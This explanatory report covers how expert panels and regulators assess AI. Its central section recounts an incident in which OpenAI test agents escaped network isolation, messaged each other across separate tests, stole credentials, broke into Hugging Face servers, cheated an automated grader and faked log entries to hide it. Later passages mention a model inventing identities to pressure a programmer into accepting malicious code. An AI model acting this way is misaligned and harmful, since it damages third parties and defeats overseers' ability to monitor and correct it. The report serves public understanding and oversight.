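According to the FAQ, the panel's first annual report was due in July 2026. The panel issued a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, and postponed the first comprehensive report until 2027, according to a UN press release (2026). Ressa told reporters that the members had written the preliminary report in about a month and a half and that its figures ran through May. Before that, they had met for three days in Madrid and held a large share of their more than 60 online meetings.

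The report runs to 58 pages and cites 386 sources. It covers seven subjects: the science of AI; its uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and children; and governance. It leaves out military AI, as the resolution requires, and chemical and biological misuse where that concerns the military.

The panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, so it did no testing of its own. It relied mainly on public benchmarks to assess what AI systems can do. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be very hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The panel's evidence on companies' safety practices came from the companies' own policies and technical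 reports. For many other questions, it drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, an earlier assessment that Bengio also chaired.

Tucker and colleagues object that the panel warns against relying on developers to assess themselves but bases its own claims on evidence from developers and people close to them. The objection is partly fair. Even METR, the source of the report's figures on how fast AI agents are improving, depends on companies for access. The panel had no better evidence, but it could have marked which figures came from developers, which from groups that depend on developers, and which from neither.

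The report's figures also went out of date quickly. The report gives a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, but by November METR's estimate was about 3.6 months.

The report shows disagreement between studies better than disagreement between panel members. In one study, employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers. A Danish study found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel concluded that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but the American figure is for a narrow age group, so part of the difference may come from which workers each study counted. IPBES would have labelled a conclusion like this with a term such as "established but incomplete". The AI panel has no such scale, and Tucker and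 colleagues recommend that it adopt one.

Governments and the press have asked the panel for recommendations, which its mandate does not allow. In June the Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped for practical ones. Bengio answered that the panel makes no recommendations, because its work would quickly become politicised if it did. In July a reporter asked about Claude Mythos and Fable 5, two Anthropic models that the US government had forced offline and had just allowed back. He asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, and got the same answer.

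In practice the report leans towards some policies. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between companies, governments and scientists, and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. Neither is quite a recommendation, and a UN forum has the advantage of including everyone. But a UN office coordinates the panel's secretariat, three staff from the UN's university helped to draft the report, and nine officials from UN agencies and departments served as rapporteurs. A footnote explains that, as a safeguard, the drafting staff answered to the panel on content. These two passages come closest to favouring an institution that helped to produce the report, though critics have looked mostly at companies and donors.

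### What the panel could not find out

In the final chapter of its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists areas where it could not draw confident conclusions. Economists do not know whether time saved on single tasks will add up to faster growth, or what AI will do to jobs overall. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but it is unclear by how much, or under what conditions this could lead to a pandemic. No common standard exists for reporting the energy and water that AI uses. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company policies, and found little evidence on whether they work. It also could not tell how people's individual dealings with AI add up to effects on a whole society.

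More research could eventually fill most of these gaps, but the report's earlier chapter on measuring AI describes a different kind. Developers see how their systems behave, and they run safety tests that they largely design themselves. Some laws require disclosures, but government experts mostly receive the test data that companies choose to share. The panel concluded that without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Outsiders cannot use some promising methods, such as examining a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, unless a company gives them access.

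Test results can also mislead the people who have them, so the panel would face this problem even if every company shared its files. A model may have memorised the answers during training, or may detect signs of a test and behave differently. Many tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

Ressa told reporters that the gaps were mostly in access and standards, and that independent evaluators and official statisticians needed a way to see how AI systems behave in real use without exposing people's private data. Bengio wanted more public money for research outside the companies. According to the UN transcript, he also warned that studies of jobs take a year or two, during which the technology moves on. The report calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for solid evidence may get it too late to act on it.

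The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the same difficulty with its timetable. Its next annual report is due at the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. By then the figures in the first report will be a year old.

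## Fast assessments of AI, including the brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Yoshua Bengio was already leading the *International AI Safety Report* before he became co-chair of the UN panel. In October 2025, the report began publishing shorter updates between its full editions because a yearly report had proved too slow. The UN panel then worked even faster, issuing a brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident in September 2026, less than four weeks after the most detailed evidence about it came out.

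### The International AI Safety Report

Governments backed the idea of the report at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Bengio has chaired it from the start. An interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024. Full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in October and November 2025. The second full report is 220 pages long and draws on 100 experts, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

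The writers come mostly from universities, think tanks and organisations that test AI systems. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, helps run the secretariat. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD have representatives on a panel that advises the chair. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this panel as giving "technical feedback only". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also had reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Bengio and the writers decide the final text, so neither a government nor a company can require a change.

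Reviewing drafts would also have been a better role for the Syngenta scientist on the pollinator assessment than writing a chapter. But while readers can see what IPBES's reviewers asked for and how the writers responded, they cannot see this for the companies that reviewed the safety report.

New results overtook the first full report before it was published. Writing ended in early December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3 that were much better than those of earlier models. Bengio added a note on the o3 results.

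The 2026 edition had to revise its estimate of what AI agents can do. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by running programs and acting on the results. A year earlier, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person just under ten minutes, and the new figure was about half an hour. Bengio's assessment also changed. When the first full report came out, he told the Guardian that agents could not yet do the long-term planning that the worst outcomes would require, according to a reprint, e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. When the second came out, he told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

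The October update covered what AI systems can do, and the November one covered safeguards and risk management. The chair and the advisory panel stayed the same for both, so the project gained speed mainly by covering less in each update.

### From the breach to the brief

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but during training in May some had started leaving messages for one another in a shared software store and had found a way online. In the July tests, the agents had to complete exercises in breaking into software, many of which were probably impossible. Hundreds of agents worked together to get a passing score anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face as part of that effort. They gained control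 of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin to exchange messages and reach the internet; an OpenAI team notices some of this late in the month |
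| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; the repairs happen to erase the messages |
| 8 July | Agents in new tests start exchanging messages again |
| 10–13 July | Agents find login credentials and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account; OpenAI agrees to an outside investigation |
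| 5 August | OpenAI staff present more details at a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. This time, OpenAI's internal tests had left evidence outside the company, and the public learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

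OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the incident. The team that noticed the messages in May worked separately from the leaders who handled the July outage, and those leaders did not realise what the agents had been doing. OpenAI acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

### What the panel gained by waiting

In July, too little information was available for a useful assessment. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed what data the agents reached or how long they had access. Executives at other AI companies were asking for details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

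Early accounts also understated the scale of the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people first thought one or two agents were involved. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that, within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises. Most of their later messages were about how to make the automated scoring program accept these answers as honest work. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues to how that program worked, though most press reports assumed they were looking for the answers. The version of the program that OpenAI used did not check how an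 agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

OpenAI's report, published the same day, puts more weight on the search for answers and calls it a primary driver of the incident. It also describes agents that kept going after they had the answers. A brief written in July would have been wrong about the size of the attack and probably about the reason for it. By late August the panel could compare two detailed accounts that agreed on most of the facts.

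### What evidence the panel had

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on disclosures by both companies, the outside investigation and wider research, according to its web page. The page mentions no private briefings and no logs that the panel obtained itself. So the panel worked from what others had published, as it had for its July report.

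Only Hugging Face's account was independent of OpenAI. It included code and other evidence from Hugging Face's systems and could show what the agents had done there, but OpenAI had the records of why they had done it.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another independent research group, examined those files at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received a set of 1,196, selected by a simpler search. They write that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report. If they had stopped after two days, the panel would have had much weaker evidence.

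They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It also commented on the draft, and they changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They state that, apart from the gaps they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One gap is how OpenAI had trained and used the model behind most of the attack. They could not question that model themselves.

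The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. The model made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Agents had also faked entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more convincing ones would have been harder to find. When Hugging Face staff tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the models' safety filters blocked part of the work, according to The Record.

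The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. It excluded three subjects that matter a great deal for policy: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The panel had to rely on OpenAI's account and general research for these subjects.

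OpenAI's report also left out the exact instructions its staff gave the agents, as Forlini points out. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only one specified weakness in the software.

### What the panel concluded

The panel treats the incident as a warning about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. According to the panel, the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated across tests that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of both companies' systems, and no human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's report supports all of this.

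In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the immediate lesson concerns a failure of basic cybersecurity. It worries more about how companies now train agents, because this training may produce agents that have goals nobody gave them, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. Bengio adds that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three were present in a real system that summer.

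The panel is more careful about the future. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It gives no probability or date for a severe case, but does not take this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. It says more capable agents may find more loopholes and hide their activity better, and a failure in one company may spread to other companies and countries. It leaves open whether safeguards designed today will work once agents can plan around them.

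The panel goes further than this once in the press release, where it sums up its findings by writing that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The incident alone does not show this. OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products, its monitoring failed to alert the researchers in charge, and it did not follow up properly on what its staff had seen in May. Evidence from agents in a well-monitored system would be a better test of the claim. The agents did get around OpenAI's repairs within days, which is a reason to worry, but the outside investigators had agreed not to examine how effective the safeguards were.

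The evidence for the claim about training is similar. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the main model for increasingly complex forms of cheating, and that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common as training went on. This fits the panel's explanation well, and a company has little reason to invent it. But only OpenAI could examine the training, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the findings.

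### Criticism of the brief

The most detailed criticism came two weeks later from Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026). The article argued that the panel had treated a company's failure as a mystery about its technology. Tucker and Dignum had already criticised the panel's July report.

They ask first why the panel chose this incident and why it presented it as a problem of AI agents, when poor security and weak oversight are familiar failures. The question is fair, because the panel has not explained how it picks subjects for briefs. But there were good reasons to pick this incident, since it had affected a second company and outsiders had seen more of the internal records than usual.

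They also object that the panel blames the model. They say the system did "exactly what it was built to do", because OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, left no legitimate way to reach it and barely enforced its rules. This argument is persuasive about the impossible exercises. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. The argument is less persuasive about the rules, because the instructions told the agents which methods were off limits, and the agents' written reasoning shows that they often recognised the attack as outside their task. OpenAI can be at fault for supervising the test badly and still have a model that ignores instructions in a way the company doesn't know how to prevent.

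Their third objection is to the brief's language. The panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, but it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of failing for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues think that the text an AI system writes while working shows only what is plausible given its training and input, and that nobody should read motives into it.

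It helps to separate what the agents did from the reasons they wrote down. The transcripts record agents running experiments that ruined their own chances of passing and gave others useful information. It is less clear whether they did so "willingly", especially because the investigators learned about many such episodes from another AI model's summaries. The investigators warn that these summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. A more neutral sentence would still have told governments what they need to know.

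Finally, the critics wanted more about making companies pay for the damage they cause. The panel mentions civil liability as an established way to do this, then lists difficulties such as proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care. Tucker and colleagues think the panel focuses mostly on technical remedies, and that liability would justify action without relying on a disputed theory of catastrophe. The panel's mandate bars it from making recommendations, but it did review practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options, and it could have given liability as much attention.

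The panel does not appear to have replied publicly. A separate dispute drew attention four days after the brief came out, when Ahmed reported on the panel's ties to AI companies' funders.

### What the panel gave up for speed

The panel had 26 days between the August reports and its own, less than IPBES allows for comments on a first draft. In that time, its members had to read well over 100 pages of new evidence, compare it with other research and agree on a text. They cannot have had time for much outside review.

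The press release names no outside reviewers and does not mention whether any panel members disagreed with the brief or whether all of them signed off on it, as they had for the July report. A quotation from one member repeats most of a sentence, which suggests the release was written in a hurry. That slip is harmless, but a mistaken inference about AI training would be much harder for readers to spot.

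The brief's release date depended more on diplomacy than on the evidence. According to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), the panel released it as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders would have it during the General Assembly's busiest week. Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days later. A November release would have allowed another two months of review, but fewer heads of government would have been in New York.

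Waiting for the next annual report, which is due in May 2027, ten months after the attack, would have been worse. OpenAI warned in August that other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as those that carried out the attack. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had promised briefs on developments as they arose, and governments would expect one on an attack like this.

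The panel could have met the September deadline with a shorter brief covering what had happened, what the evidence was and what the investigators had not examined. The basic facts of the incident were well documented by then and unlikely to change much, so this brief would have needed relatively little review. The conclusions about training and safeguards needed more review, and the panel could have published them later, after specialists who disagreed with its members had read them. Staff from OpenAI and Hugging Face could have checked the facts, as they do for the *International AI Safety Report*, without any say over the conclusions.

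The brief is labelled "advance unedited version", a common UN term for a document that the organisation's editors have not yet checked. A diplomat might therefore expect the final version to have the same findings, with only the language corrected. The label does not show which findings outside experts had reviewed, and a plain statement of this would have been more useful.

The panel plans to post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones below them, so readers can compare them. TEAP did something similar when its final report on CFC-11 showed a crossed-out sentence from the preliminary one. But the governments that had asked about CFC-11 were waiting for TEAP's final report, whereas many people who heard about the AI brief in September will never look at a second version. Xinhua took its headline from the part of the press release with the least evidence behind it,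 the claim that safeguards are unravelling.

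## How outside assessors get evidence from AI companies

The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on what three outside investigators had learned as guests at OpenAI's offices. Most outsiders who see an AI company's internal evidence get it by agreement with the company. A European Union law now also lets officials demand the evidence and pass some of it to independent experts. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 shows that a company will reveal a lot by agreement, but that little of it may reach the public.

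### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. If each model helps to build the next, progress could accelerate sharply, and the first signs would appear inside a company. A METR team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, did roughly the work of two or three full-time employees, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

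In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received from Anthropic. Anthropic provided measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. It also shared its own analyses of how much AI was helping, its forecasts for a future model, and the date each model became available to most employees. That date is useful, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, because employees may be using a model while the public still knows only its predecessor.

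Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR still got more than it had expected. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. In October Anthropic also announced that six METR employees were working in its offices and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, responded that besides access, evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat most of METR's analysis.

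METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed all of this. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions, a conflict of interest that remains even when disclosed.

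### How METR reached its estimate

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared two growth rates:

acceleration = (growth in the score since October 2025) / (growth from March 2024 to October 2025)

The result was 1.9, so Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year.

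The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9 when it used other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look larger than it was.

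When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The best models also already answer most of the questions on many of the benchmarks correctly, which leaves little room for higher scores.

After weighing the index alongside other internal evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The team guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's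 staff disagreed about how much of the gain came from AI, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether a finding depended on it. According to the assessment, Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" but left the broadest conclusions about risk intact. Its stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers.

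METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. The table lists key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of forecasts and the bottlenecks that might slow research down. The missing details about bottlenecks are a serious loss for readers, because whether the acceleration continues depends largely on those bottlenecks.

Earlier projects had involved fewer important redactions. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

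The difference probably has more to do with the subject than with Anthropic becoming more secretive. Learning which research methods work would help a competitor much more than learning that an agent might evade a monitor. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is therefore plausible, and they may even benefit the public, since publishing the details could speed up every developer. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove. It could have given the same reason for removing a finding that was merely embarrassing, and only METR and Anthropic know whether it did.

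A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in a letter from its chair, Liam Byrne, on 27 November. Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that the danger of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the material, but does not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in private. He is right, although Anthropic might still worry about leaks, and the MPs would need specialists to interpret it. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives nobody else a right to see the evidence.

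### The difference from Anthropic's August report

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR saw a private version that was less definite. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the acceleration just below a factor of two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reports. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

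The public sentence was consistent with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

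The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define dramatic acceleration. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published text that Anthropic had already met the threshold. In early November, Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it might meet it imminently. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

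In May, METR (2026) also found problems in Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A panel that had only the company's summary of the survey could not have found the miscounted answer.

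### What a reader can still check

Anyone can run benchmarks on the models that Anthropic has released. But Mowshowitz points out that these models alone could also be explained by a sudden improvement in one model, Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate of progress. The unreleased models make that explanation much less likely. METR's chart includes their scores, so readers can redo the fit, but they have to trust that the scores are accurate until Anthropic releases the models, which it may never do.

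Readers can also check whether the published figures are consistent with one another. Cotra tried this with the doubling of overall progress. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms. Since growth in training compute had not sped up, she estimated that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. She then assumed that the work of researchers (L) and the computing power for experiments (C) matter equally:

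rate of improvement in algorithms ∝ √(L × C)

If C is no larger than it would have been anyway, doubling or tripling the rate takes four to nine times as much work. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about twelve times faster at their own work.

The two numbers agree well, but their agreement is weak support. Staff answered the polls with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's answer also depends heavily on the square root. If researchers' work counted for only a third of the total, the same calculation would give a range of 8 to 27 before allowing for harder ideas.

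White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This agreement is weak evidence, because a company may want its progress to look fast if it is preparing to sell shares, or slow if it expects regulation. The estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration is the hardest to check. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, so readers have only METR's judgement.

### The EU's scientific panel

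The EU's AI Act set up a scientific panel to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The panel mainly advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for those rules. It is closer to a regulator's technical advisers than to TEAP or IPBES, because it works on particular models and problems instead of summarising a whole field for governments.

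On 1 June 2026 the Commission announced the panel's 60 members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The rules allow no more than 60. Members serve for two years, and the Commission can reappoint them. At least four-fifths must be citizens of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or if it thinks the model belongs in the law's category of models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel (31 of the 60 members). The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and ask the company to take measures. It can also add the model to the systemic-risk category,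 which obliges the company to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents.

To get information from a company, the panel has to go through the Commission. The steps come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. The member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, explains why the panel needs the information.
2. At least a third of the members support the request.
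3. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It can refuse.
4. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission sends the request to the company.
5. The rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two people, read the answer through a secure system. They must first declare how they will use and protect it.

Twenty members have to support a request, but only three are allowed to read the answer. If the answer leads to an alert, 31 members have to vote for it, and most of them may not have seen the evidence. They would depend on their three colleagues much as the public depends on METR.

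The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer, whereas Anthropic was free to refuse METR's requests. But METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and could ask researchers what a number meant. A company's lawyers can answer a written request accurately and still leave out the context that would make the answer useful. The Commission can partly make up for this by evaluating a model itself, and it may appoint members of the panel to carry out the evaluation.

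The public may see little more of the evidence than it did in METR's case. The secretariat publishes the panel's opinions, except where they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

### Excluding people who work for AI companies

Members of the EU panel may not be employed by any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. These rules are much stricter than the UN panel's. UN panel members from companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind would have to leave their jobs to join the EU panel.

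The Commission's stated reasons are to avoid conflicts of interest and ensure trust in the panel's work. The pollinator assessment had such a conflict, because a Syngenta scientist helped write the chapter that covered her employer's insecticides. An alert from the EU panel could also hurt a company far more directly than an IPBES chapter, because an alert can lead to new legal duties.

Trade secrets are another good reason for the exclusion. Engineers from competing firms could check one another's claims on TEAP's committees only because their employers let competitors hear the details. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep it from other developers, so it would be very unlikely to send the same evidence to a panel that included someone from Google or Meta.

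The exclusion deprives the panel of expertise, because few people outside the largest companies have trained a frontier model. Outsiders may not know which records a company keeps, so they may ask for the wrong ones and get useless answers. They may also fail to notice when a figure looks wrong. METR was at least able to ask the people who had produced the data.

The regulation leaves some ways to get this knowledge. The ban applies only during a member's term, so a former OpenAI engineer can serve. If three members ask for a hearing, the chair can have the secretariat organise one with companies and others, and the Commission must publish the list of participants and the conclusions. Company engineers can therefore explain how their systems work without voting on an alert. The AI Office also gets technical help from outside the panel, including from METR.

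Anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with its provider, so the ban has to depend on whether a contract could affect the member's independence. That will be hard to decide in some cases, such as a university laboratory with a research contract from Google or an evaluator that relies on companies for access and free computing. A strict reading would exclude some of the outsiders who know the companies best.

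Members must declare any other interests that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family. The secretariat publishes these declarations, as TEAP's secretariat does, and helps to manage conflicts, so members do not have to judge one another. The Commission also pays members who do work for the AI Office, which makes them less dependent on an employer's goodwill than TEAP's volunteers are. But the rules set no waiting period after a term ends, so a member could take a job at a company the month after advising on its model.

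### The Commission's first use of its powers

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to an August report by The Next Web, a technology news site, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can act without an alert from the scientific panel.

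The Commission turned first to OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By mid-October it had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report summarised by The Next Web. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

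Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over such tests, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on sale. If they are right, the EU's powers are weakest over unreleased models, where outsiders most need them. METR's case for an acceleration at Anthropic depended on such models, and a company can use a model internally for months before selling it. Others argue that a test is no longer just research once the agents have broken into someone else's servers. The investigations could force the Commission to take a position.

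### State laws and government testers

California and New York rely more on publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from 1 January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 summary by the news site The Paypers.

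Under these laws, the public can see what a company has promised to do, and a panel can compare different companies' promises. Both can learn much less about what happened afterwards. In California, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law. Large developers must also send that office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, including unreleased models. Companies may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. METR could give its readers a similar explanation only because it had negotiated the right to do so.

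Government testing institutes can examine the models themselves. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Anthropic's account, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities during one of the British institute's tests to press a real programmer into accepting malicious code. The institute reported finding no evidence of real-world harm.

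An institute that can run a model can repeat a test, change the conditions and look for behaviour that the company missed. METR could not do this with Anthropic's unreleased models. But running a model shows little about how fast its developer is progressing or how much AI helped to build it, so an assessor needs the company's records to find out. The agreements are also voluntary, so an institute has to consider how a critical finding might affect its access to the next model.

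### Published, shared in confidence and not shared

The evidence about Anthropic falls into three groups:

| Status | Example | Who can examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The rise in Anthropic's benchmark index and METR's range of estimates | Anyone |
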